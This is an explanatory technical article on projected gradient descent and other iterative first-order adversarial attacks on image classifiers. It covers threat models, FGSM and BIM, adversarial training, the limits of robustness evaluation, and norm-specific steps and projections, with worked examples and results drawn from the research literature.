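# Projected Gradient Descent and Iterative First-Order Adversarial Attacks

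## The problem an iterative attack tries to solve

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm for finding small changes to an image that make an image classifier give the wrong answer. It is the best known of the iterative first-order attacks. These attacks calculate how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error, change the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, pull the result back if it is too far from the original image, and repeat. Researchers call the resulting images adversarial examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported them for deep neural networks in 2013, with changes too small for a person to notice. PGD has since become the standard tool for training classifiers to resist such changes and for measuring how well they resist. It can miss harmful changes that exist, so these measurements can overstate a classifier's resistance.

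### Classifiers and their gradients

An image classifier takes an image x, a list of d pixel values, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each of C classes. It predicts the class with the largest of these logits, z₁ to z_C. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so class i gets pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted class also has the highest probability.

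Training means adjusting the classifier's parameters, θ, until a loss function L(θ, x, y) is small on a set of labelled images, where y is the true class of x. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class:

L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

It approaches zero as p_y approaches 1 and grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0.

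Training requires the gradient of this loss with respect to θ, which measures how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Backpropagation computes this gradient, and it can also compute the gradient with respect to the pixels while θ stays fixed. This input gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel value. A first-order attack uses only input gradients and the model's outputs.

Computing ∇ₓL directly requires white-box access. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) define this as complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters, whereas a black-box attacker observes only outputs. They acknowledge that real attackers rarely have white-box access. Researchers still test with it because it comes closest to the worst case.

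### What the attacker may change

Without some limit the problem is trivial, since an attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a truck. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make. In nearly all work on PGD it is a norm ball: every perturbation δ whose size, in some chosen norm, is at most ε. The commonest norm is L∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, so that the ball is a box reaching ε to either side of the original in every coordinate. The altered image must also still be an image. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the allowed set is

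Δ = { δ : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and every pixel of x + δ lies in [0, 1] }

Three datasets account for most published results, each with a customary ε under L∞. MNIST contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and its usual ε is 0.3. People can still read the digits after a change this large because the original pixels are close to pure black or white. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Its usual ε is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, usually in 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian husky and Alaskan malamute. Its usual ε is 4/255. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the MNIST and CIFAR-10 values. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet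 values for its public leaderboard of robust models.

These sizes are chosen so that no allowed change should alter the true label. But some changes outside the box also preserve the label. Rotating a photograph slightly, for example, moves it far outside the box. Croce and colleagues therefore call robustness inside a small norm ball necessary but not sufficient.

### The inner maximization and its surrogate

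With the model and the image fixed, the attacker's task is

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in Δ

Mądry and colleagues call this the inner maximization, because it sits inside a larger training problem.

The attacker wants a wrong prediction, which is measured by the 0-1 loss, equal to 1 when the classifier errs and 0 when it does not. Gradient methods cannot maximize this loss directly. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the prediction, so the loss is flat nearly everywhere and its gradient is zero. The loss jumps at the boundary between two classes and has no gradient there. Attacks therefore maximize a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that tends to be high when the classifier is wrong, and check the prediction separately. Cross-entropy is the most common surrogate.

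Cross-entropy is an imperfect substitute for misclassification. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the true class probability 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. Its prediction is correct, and its cross-entropy is 0.92. If it instead gives the true class 0.45 and one other class 0.55, its prediction is wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack can therefore raise the loss substantially without causing a misclassification.

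The other difficulty is that a deep network's loss is not concave in δ. If it were, repeatedly taking uphill steps of a suitable size would lead to the maximum. Mądry and colleagues found many separate local maxima inside the box around a single image. If an attack stops at one of them, gradients alone cannot reveal whether there is a higher one elsewhere.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

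The simplest response is to pretend that the loss is linear. That is how Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, arrived at the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Write g for the input gradient at x. To first order,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker controls only the sum. Under L∞ each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε whatever the others do, so the best choice is to push every pixel the full distance in the direction of its own gradient entry:

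δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This raises the linearized loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Clipping to the valid pixel range finishes the job.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that neural networks were close to linear, because designers choose nonlinear components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. A linear score over n inputs with average weight size w̄ can shift by ε·w̄·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single pixel moves by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, that shift is about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions to the score mostly cancel. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate to 99.9% for a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network.

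A two-pixel image shows when one step is enough. Suppose there are two classes, and let m be the wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit, so that the classifier errs exactly when m is positive. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + exp(m)), which rises whenever m rises. Let both pixels start at 0.5, let ε = 0.1, and let the model be linear:

m = −0.3 + 3δ₁ − δ₂

The classifier is correct at δ = 0. The gradient has signs (+, −), so FGSM moves to (0.1, −0.1), where m = 0.1 and the prediction flips. No allowed perturbation does better, because 3δ₁ − δ₂ cannot exceed 0.4 inside the box.

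Now add a curved term:

m = −0.3 + 3δ₁ − δ₂ + 40δ₁δ₂

The gradient at δ = 0 is unchanged, so FGSM takes the same step. The values at the four corners of the box are as follows.

| δ₁, δ₂ | m, linear model | m, curved model |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1, −0.1 (the FGSM step) | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| +0.1, +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| −0.1, −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| −0.1, +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.1 |

On the curved model, there is an adversarial example at another corner, but FGSM gains nothing because the gradient for the second pixel changes sign along the way. An attack that moved each pixel by only 0.04 and then recomputed the gradient would start moving the second pixel up and reach that corner within a few more steps. An iterative attack can still get stuck at the corner (−0.1, −0.1), a local maximum where every allowed move lowers m and the classifier is still correct.

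Real networks look more like the curved model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends significantly more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This counts against the linear explanation of adversarial examples and is a good reason to take more than one step. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) advise against using FGSM for either attack or defence, because the gradient at a point may not predict how the model behaves nearby.

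### Training against the attack

Most of the robust models that researchers attack come from adversarial training, which puts the inner maximization inside the usual training problem:

minimize over θ the average, over labelled images (x, y), of max L(θ, x + δ, y) for δ in Δ

The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker moves second, with full knowledge of θ. In practice, each training step attacks a batch of images, usually with a few steps of PGD, and then updates θ to lower the loss on the altered images. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* trains a small MNIST network this way at ε = 0.1, and error under PGD falls from 71% to 2.8%. On harder data, adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues gets 87.3% of them right after adversarial training, compared with 95.2% after normal training.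 *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the best recent robust models have narrowed this gap but not closed it.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the threat model. An experimenter instead measures the share that it classifies correctly before and after one particular attack. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered image and confirm the error. If the attack fails, either no adversarial example exists in the box or the attack did not find one. On the curved two-pixel model, a search that starts near (−0.1, −0.1) stops there, so the experimenter wrongly counts the image as robust.

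Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. If two attacks run on the same model under the same threat model, the lower figure is closer to the true value. Comparing two models under one attack is much less reliable, since a model may score higher because it is more robust or only because the attack works badly on it. Croce and colleagues warn that a poor step size or too few iterations is enough to make a model look more robust than it is.

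The bound can be very loose. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence whose inventors, testing only with FGSM, had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give them all one label, which is right about 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. The gap is smaller for Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network, which scores 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reduced the same network's accuracy to 44.03% with a stronger variant of PGD.

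Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A simple method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel may have and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. If the true class scores highest even in the worst case within the output ranges, no attack within the allowed pixel ranges can succeed on that image. The computed ranges are wider than necessary, so the method fails to certify many images that are in fact robust. True robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

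Closing the gap exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case, but it is feasible for small networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) encoded the question as an optimization problem with yes-or-no variables and solved it for every MNIST test image. The figures below, converted from their error rates, are for one small architecture tested at four perturbation sizes.

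| ε | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Earlier certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

PGD's estimate of robustness is nearly perfect at ε = 0.1 but almost ten points too high at ε = 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD is much more likely to fail to find an adversarial example when the nearest one lies close to the edge of the box. In every row, the certified bound is further from the true value than PGD's estimate, even though these networks were trained to optimize for certification.

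Adversarially trained networks are harder to verify exactly. For one with the same architecture, at ε = 0.1, the exact solver needed almost forty times as long per image. It timed out on some images, so the true error is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%. PGD had found an error of 4.10%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) still describes such networks as difficult to verify, so for most of them the only informative figure is the upper bound on robust accuracy from an attack.

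## From the basic iterative method to projected gradient descent

FGSM fails on the curved two-pixel model because the gradient changes along the way, so the obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called this attack the basic iterative method (BIM) in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*.

### The basic iterative method

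BIM starts at the original image, x⁰ = x, and repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Each iteration moves every pixel value by the step size α. Clip then brings any value outside its allowed range back to the nearest limit. With pixel values from 0 to 255, that range runs from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(255, xᵢ + ε), so one operation enforces both the ε-box and the limits of a valid image.

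Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1, a single brightness level, and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations, with ε also in brightness levels. That gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They chose the formula as a rule of thumb that would give a pixel enough steps to reach the edge of the box but keep the computation manageable. It leaves few spare steps. At ε = 8, a pixel that moves the wrong way on two of its ten steps ends at most 6 levels from where it began.

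The curved model from the previous section, m = −0.3 + 3δ₁ − δ₂ + 40δ₁δ₂, is small enough to follow by hand. The gradient of m is (3 + 40δ₂, −1 + 40δ₁), and the gradient of the cross-entropy has the same signs. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, BIM takes this path:

| Step | Gradient signs | Before clipping | After clipping | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0, 0) | −0.300 |
| 1 | (+, −) | (0.04, −0.04) | (0.04, −0.04) | −0.204 |
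| 2 | (+, +) | (0.08, 0) | (0.08, 0) | −0.060 |
| 3 | (+, +) | (0.12, 0.04) | (0.10, 0.04) | 0.120 |
| 4 | (+, +) | (0.14, 0.08) | (0.10, 0.08) | 0.240 |
| 5 | (+, +) | (0.14, 0.12) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.300 |

The first step moves toward the same useless corner as FGSM. At the second step, the gradient for δ₂ has changed sign, so δ₂ reverses direction. The third step would take δ₁ to 0.12, so clipping returns it to 0.10, while δ₂ moves by the full step. The classifier misclassifies the input from then on, and two more steps reach the best corner of the box.

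### Aiming at the least likely class

BIM only pushes an image away from its true class. On ImageNet it may do no more than turn one breed of sled dog into another. For more interesting mistakes, Kurakin and colleagues added the least-likely-class method. It picks the class y_LL to which the network gives the lowest probability on the original image, and then steps downhill on the loss for that class:

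xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip( xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y_LL)) )

The step size and number of steps are the same as for BIM. An attack that aims at a chosen class is called targeted, and one that accepts any wrong class is called untargeted.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3, a network with no defence. FGSM roughly halved its accuracy even at the smallest ε, but larger perturbations then helped little until ε passed 32, and at the largest values the noise made the images unrecognizable to people too. BIM did better than FGSM below ε = 48 and then stopped improving. The same three researchers gave exact figures in a companion paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). The network got 78.3% of the unaltered images right. FGSM left its accuracy at 31–37% for ε between 2 and 32, and the iterative attacks left the following:

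| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Least-likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

BIM's plateau near 26% overestimates this undefended network's robust accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. At ε = 16, the least-likely-class method leaves the network right on only 0.7% of images, so adversarial examples exist for nearly all of them, but BIM fails to find them for about a quarter. Both attacks search the same box with the same step size and number of steps, and differ only in the loss they optimize.

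### Iterative perturbations are fragile

The *Physical World* in the first paper's title refers to another experiment, in which Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light, cropped the photographs and gave them to the same network. They reported a destruction rate, which is the share of images misclassified because of an attack that the network classified correctly after printing and photographing.

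In the companion paper, Kurakin and colleagues measured how often adversarial images transfer, that is, how often images made to fool one Inception v3 network also fool another with a different random initialization. All the figures below are for ε = 16.

| Attack | Error rate on the attacked network | Transfer to a second network | Destruction rate in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 12.5% |
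| BIM | 78% | 46% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 100% | 13% | 72.2% |

The more effective an attack is against its own target, the less effective its images are in other settings. The network correctly classified 36.4% of the photographed FGSM images and 60.0% of the photographed least-likely-class images, although it had classified only 1% of the latter correctly in digital form. Each destruction rate is based on at most 102 images, so the individual values are rough, but the three attacks ranked in the same order at all four values of ε.

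Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks rely on "subtle co-adaptations" between pixels. Unlike FGSM, an iterative attack repeatedly adjusts each pixel to suit the current values of the others, so its success may depend on an exact combination of pixel values that is lost when the image is printed and photographed.

Some of their other results fit this explanation. Changes in brightness or contrast, which shift all the pixels together, undid fewer than 5% of BIM's successes. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which alter pixels relative to their neighbours, undid as many as 80–90% for the iterative methods. The researchers also repeated the photograph test using only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence. The destruction rate for FGSM fell from 12.5% to 5.1%, as one would expect if confident mistakes are harder to undo, but for BIM it rose from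 40.4% to 60.0%.

The transfer results may have a similar cause. The companion paper suggests that iterative methods overfit to the parameters of the network under attack. These limitations don't make iterative methods worse for measuring robustness, because the threat model gives the attacker full access to the network and lets the attacker set pixel values directly.

### Projected gradient descent

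Kurakin and colleagues also tried to train networks to resist these attacks. Training on a one-step version of the least-likely-class attack raised accuracy under that attack to 74.5% at ε = 8, but accuracy under the iterative version was only 3.0%. Training on FGSM images led to a problem they called label leaking. The network became more accurate on attacked images (88.7% at ε = 8) than on clean ones (76.6%), because FGSM uses the true label to build the perturbation and the network had learned to recognize the pattern. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are less predictable. But training on iterative images did not help in their experiments, and they wondered whether it would only help much larger networks.

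A year later, Mądry and colleagues made training on iterative adversarial examples work on the smaller MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. They also found that small networks could fail to learn anything useful from this training, and they widened their CIFAR-10 network tenfold. Their attack was the BIM loop started from a random point, which they called projected gradient descent. The name follows the convention in optimization of minimizing a function, since increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

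The pseudocode below follows *pgd_attack.py*, a copy of the attack code for their public CIFAR-10 challenge, with pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1.

```
Input: image x, true class y, limit ε, step size α, number of steps T

1   x' ← x + noise, drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε] for each pixel value
2   x' ← clip x' to [0, 1]
3   repeat T times:
4       g  ← gradient of L(θ, x', y) with respect to x'
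5       x' ← x' + α · sign(g)
6       x' ← clip x' to [x − ε, x + ε]
7       x' ← clip x' to [0, 1]
8   return x'
```

Lines 1 and 2 choose the random start. Line 4 takes the most compute because it needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Running 20 steps therefore takes about 20 times as much compute as FGSM. Line 5 uses the sign of the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest ascent under L∞. Mądry and colleagues preferred it to the raw gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose.

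Lines 6 and 7 perform the projection. Projecting a point onto a set means replacing it with the nearest point in the set. For a box, clipping each coordinate separately gives that point. When two boxes overlap, clipping to one and then the other gives the nearest point in their overlap.

The formula printed in the 2017 paper takes the gradient at the original x in every step. This must be a slip, because every step would then go in the same direction, and an attack that started at x would end at the same corner as FGSM. The code recomputes the gradient at the current point.

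A random start can help an attack or make it fail. On the two-pixel model, BIM succeeds from (0, 0), but a PGD run that starts at (−0.06, −0.09) gets stuck at the local maximum in the corner (−0.1, −0.1). Experimenters therefore often run PGD several times on each image and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds.

### Which point to return

The code above always takes all T steps and returns the last point, even if an earlier point fooled the classifier and the last one does not. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found this behaviour in the PGD implementations of four widely used attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. As of July 2026, Torchattacks still returned the last point.

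The effect of this bug depends on the model. Pintor and colleagues re-ran published evaluations on 100 images each and counted how often PGD found an adversarial example but then moved past it and returned a harmless image. This happened on 23% of images for a defence that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, and on 33% for one that randomly transforms the input. Both defences make the loss very erratic. The failure never occurred on an undefended network or an adversarially trained one, where the loss is smoother. The bug therefore makes the defences whose robustness is most in doubt look more robust than they are.

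The fix is to keep the best point seen so far. This requires only one extra evaluation, at the final point, because the attack already computes the classifier's outputs at every earlier point to get the gradient. The attack should prefer misclassified points over correctly classified ones, and then prefer higher loss. A correctly classified point can have a higher cross-entropy than a misclassified one, so an attack that kept only the highest-loss point could discard a successful adversarial example.

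An attack may also stop as soon as it succeeds. When measuring robust accuracy, this saves time without changing the result. On the two-pixel model, BIM could stop after step 3. In adversarial training, the goal is to find the highest loss in the box, so the attack should continue after it succeeds. In the example, m rises from 0.12 to 0.30 over the last two steps.

### What separates the names

Under L∞, BIM and PGD use the same update and clipping. The only difference is that BIM starts from the original image and PGD starts from a random point in the box. CleverHans implements both in one class, with a setting for the random start that selects between them. BIM is also called iterative FGSM, the name the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses for Kurakin and colleagues' attack. PGD can also mean any attack that alternates gradient steps with projection, in any norm and from any starting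 point, whereas the original BIM is specific to L∞.

Authors name and describe these methods loosely. Mądry and colleagues first present the method without a random start and label it FGSMᵏ, for k steps of FGSM. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, describes BIM as PGD without random initialization "or explicit projection steps", although BIM's clipping is the projection. NIST writes that PGD minimizes the loss function, but an untargeted attack maximizes the usual training loss. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) more accurately calls PGD "essentially a multi-step BIM with a random start point".

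*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack, but "accuracy under PGD" means little without the attack's settings. CleverHans and Torchattacks both default to 10 steps, but CleverHans uses ε = 0.3 with step size α = 0.05, a sixth of ε, while Torchattacks uses ε = 8/255 with α = 2/255, a quarter of ε.

The loop is older than these names. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) describes an attack meant to disguise malicious files from a detector that gives each file a score, with high scores meaning malicious. The attack moves the file's features a fixed distance down the gradient of the score, projects the result back whenever it is more than d_max from the original, and stops when progress stalls. Biggio's course slides, *ML Security* (2022), describe this as projected gradient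 descent.

The attack by Biggio and colleagues differs from BIM in that it scales the gradient to unit length instead of taking the sign of each component. It can also include an extra term that pulls the file towards known harmless files, because a detector's score may be unreliable in regions where it saw no training data. Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on support vector machines and small neural networks, using handwritten digits and malicious PDF files. They continued the attack past the first success, because a defender could catch a barely disguised file by shifting the detection threshold slightly.

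Mądry and colleagues described projected gradient descent as the standard method for large-scale constrained optimization, and did not claim to have invented it either. Their contribution was to study how well it solves the inner maximization, to argue from many restarts that no other first-order attack would do much better, and to show that networks could learn to resist it.

### The 2017 CIFAR-10 result

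Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network against 7-step PGD with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, then attacked it in several ways.

| Attack | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| PGD | 7 | 50.0% |
| PGD | 20 | 45.8% |
| PGD on a loss built from logit differences | 30 | 46.8% |

The 7-step test uses the same attack as training, and 13 more steps lower the accuracy by another 4.2 points. Seven steps of 2 levels cover 14 levels, but the box is 16 levels wide. About one pixel value in eight therefore starts too far from a given edge to reach it in 7 steps, while 20 steps are more than enough to cross the box. The researchers chose 20 because changing other settings did not lower the accuracy significantly.

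They also tested the network on adversarial images made using other networks. Seven-step PGD images from an independently trained copy of the network left accuracy at 64.2%, compared with 67.0% for FGSM images. The iterative attack therefore transferred slightly better, unlike in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments. Images from a normally trained network had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 86.0%.

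Later networks have surpassed these figures. By 2023, a network trained with 50 million extra synthetic images had reached 71.07% accuracy at the same ε and 93.27% on unaltered images, according to a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard in Carlini's *Initial Query*. The 71.07% was also measured against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than 20 steps of PGD.

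## How the norm decides the step and the projection

The attacks described so far step along the sign of the gradient and then clip each pixel value. Both operations follow from the L∞ norm, and an attack that uses a different norm needs a different step and projection. The main alternatives are L2, the straight-line length of the perturbation, and L1, the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. For CIFAR-10, *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives 0.5 as the standard L2 limit and uses 12 for L1.

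An L1 budget of 12 lets the attacker change 12 of an image's 3,072 pixel values from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 by about one brightness level each. An L∞ attacker may change every value by 8/255, but that perturbation has an L1 norm of 96 and an L2 norm of 1.7, far over the limits for both norms. Changing a single value by 0.5 fits within the L1 and L2 limits but is 16 times the L∞ limit. A network that resists attacks in one norm can therefore still be vulnerable to attacks in another.

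### The steepest step

Write g for the gradient of the loss at the current point. A small step v raises the loss by about gᵀv, the sum of gᵢvᵢ over all pixel values. The steepest direction is the one that raises the loss most among all steps of a given size:

maximize gᵀv subject to ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The best step depends on the norm because the norm determines which steps are equally large. The dual norm of the gradient g is the maximum first-order gain per unit of step size.

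- Under L∞, the best step is sign(g), as in FGSM, and the gain is the L1 norm of g.
- Under L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives gᵀv ≤ ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂, with equality when v points the same way as g. The best step is g/‖g‖₂, and the gain is the L2 norm of g.
- Under L1, the pixel values share one budget, and a unit spent on pixel value i gains |gᵢ|. The best choice is to spend everything on the largest |gᵢ|. The gain is the L∞ norm of g.

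For g = (3, −4, 0.5), this gives the following.

| Norm | Steepest direction | Gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (1, −1, 1) | 3 + 4 + 0.5 = 7.5 |
| L2 | (0.597, −0.796, 0.100) | √25.25 ≈ 5.02 |
| L1 | (0, −1, 0) | 4 |

The L∞ step moves the third pixel value as far as the others, although this adds only 0.5 to the gain. The L2 step moves it an eighth as far as the second, and the L1 step does not change it. The gains can't be used to rank the norms by strength, because a unit step under L∞ is a much larger change than a unit step under L1.

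PGD multiplies the steepest direction by the step size α and adds the result to the current perturbation. As Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) note in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, this differs from textbook projected gradient descent, which steps along the gradient itself. The L∞ attack of Mądry and colleagues is therefore, strictly speaking, a steepest-ascent method.

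### Returning to the ball

If a step leaves the ball, projection moves the perturbation to the nearest point inside, measured by L2 distance whichever norm defines the ball.

For L∞, this is the clipping that BIM and PGD use. For L2, projection shrinks the whole perturbation by the factor ε/‖δ‖₂, which keeps its direction. For L1, it subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every entry and sets to zero any entry smaller than λ:

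δᵢ → sign(δᵢ) · max(|δᵢ| − λ, 0)

The value of λ must make the remaining sizes add up to ε. Suppose ε = 1 and δ = (0.9, −0.6, 0.1), which has an L1 norm of 1.6. Removing the excess of 0.6 equally would reduce the size of each entry by 0.2, but the third entry's size is only 0.1. The projection therefore sets the third entry to zero and removes the remaining 0.5 equally from the sizes of the other two, so λ = 0.25 and the result is (0.65, −0.35, 0).

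For a full image, an L1 projection algorithm sorts the entries of the perturbation by size to find which ones stay nonzero. With d pixel values, this takes time proportional to d log d, which is short compared with the time needed to compute a gradient. Repeated L1 projection tends to erase small changes, so L1 attacks usually alter few pixels.

### Is the sign necessary?

The steepest-ascent argument for using the sign applies to a small step from inside the box. After several steps, most pixel values have reached the edge and can move only inwards, so the sign step is not necessarily the best update. Taking the sign also discards magnitude, so the gradient entries of 0.5 and −4 in the example above produce steps of the same size.

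To see whether this matters, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, compared three L∞ updates. One was ordinary signed PGD, and another replaced sign(g) with g. The third, which they call raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a hidden perturbation h that it never clips:

h → h + α · ∇ₓL(θ, x + clip(h), y)

RGD computes gradients at the clipped image, so the network only receives allowed inputs, and it clips h once more at the end. Between steps, h keeps the part of a large step that goes past the edge, which ordinary clipping would discard. If large steps have moved a pixel value well past the edge in h, one small step back does not move the clipped value off the edge.

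The researchers tuned the step size separately for each method. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, accuracy fell as follows.

| Update | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixel values at the edge after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 65.5% | 46.7% | 43.2% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient | 58.7% | 46.7% | 44.5% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.7% | 45.1% | 42.9% | 70.6% |

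The raw gradient does better than its sign at first but worse by the end. Many pixel values have small gradients and stay near where they began. Yang and colleagues conclude that the sign helps because it produces larger changes. Their supporting theorem, for a network with one hidden layer, gives only an upper limit on how much a step can raise the loss, so it shows that larger changes allow larger gains but doesn't show that they cause them. RGD also did best with fewer pixel values at the edge than signed PGD.

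Across 19 combinations of network and ε, seven steps of RGD left accuracy 0 to 1.15 percentage points lower than seven steps of signed PGD. The difference shrinks with more steps. Yang and colleagues also replaced the first two updates of a 100-step Auto-PGD attack (APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size) with RGD updates, which lowered accuracy by a further 0 to 0.33 points on 11 networks. An attack evidently doesn't need the sign, but removing it makes little difference in a long evaluation.

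The sign also makes the step size easier to choose, as Mądry and colleagues believed. Yang and colleagues searched for signed step sizes between 0.2ε and 2ε, but for raw gradients they had to search from 1 to 30,000 or more, because input gradients are small and their scale varies.

Yang and colleagues report much larger benefits from RGD in adversarial training, where it raised robust accuracy by 1.7 to 16.8 points. This evidence is weaker because they tested the trained networks only with 10-step PGD, and because some of the PGD-trained networks in the comparison had unusually low robust accuracy, down to 26%.

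### The pixel range changes the projection

The perturbation must also keep every pixel value within the valid range. A common shortcut is to project onto the ball and then clip to the range. This is exact under L∞, where both operations act on each pixel value separately. Under L2 and L1, the pixel values share a perturbation budget, and the shortcut can leave part of it unused.

Take a two-pixel image x = (0.7, 0.5), so its pixels can rise by at most 0.3 and 0.5. Let ε = 0.5 in each norm, and suppose a step has produced the perturbation (0.8, 0.6).

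| Norm | After projecting onto the ball | After clipping to the pixel range | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.5) |
| L2 | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| L1 | (0.35, 0.15) | (0.3, 0.15) | (0.3, 0.2) |

In the L2 row, projecting onto the ball changes the first pixel by 0.4, but that pixel can change by only 0.3. Clipping removes the excess and leaves the second pixel unchanged, so the perturbation ends with length 0.42. The exact projection accounts for the first pixel's limit and increases the second pixel's change to 0.4, for a length of exactly 0.5. Under L1, projecting and then clipping also falls short, using 0.45 of the budget. This shortcut is exact in all three norms when no pixel reaches the end of its range.

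The exact projections are not much harder to compute. Let rᵢ be the room that pixel value i has in the direction of its change. For L1, Croce and Hein proved that the solution is

δᵢ → sign(δᵢ) · min( max(|δᵢ| − λ, 0), rᵢ )

If clipping to the pixel range already brings the total within ε, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes the total equal to ε. In the example, λ = 0.4. The total decreases piecewise linearly as λ increases, so an algorithm can sort the points where the slope changes and find the right segment. The running time still grows as d log d. For L2, the solution multiplies every entry by the same factor and then limits entry i to rᵢ. The factor that makes the length equal to ε after this limit is applied is 2/3 in the example.

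Croce and Hein also proved that the L1 shortcut never ends farther from the original image, in L1 distance, than the exact projection, and usually ends closer. They simulated attack steps on random images. When a step changed fewer than about 50 pixel values, the shortcut landed deep inside the ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface. An attack that uses the shortcut therefore has trouble reaching perturbations as large as the budget allows.

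The problem is worst for L1 because the usual L1 budget is so large that individual pixel values often reach 0 or 1. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only about two brightness levels, so the pixel range seldom matters. It should matter more on MNIST, where most pixels are already at 0 or 1.

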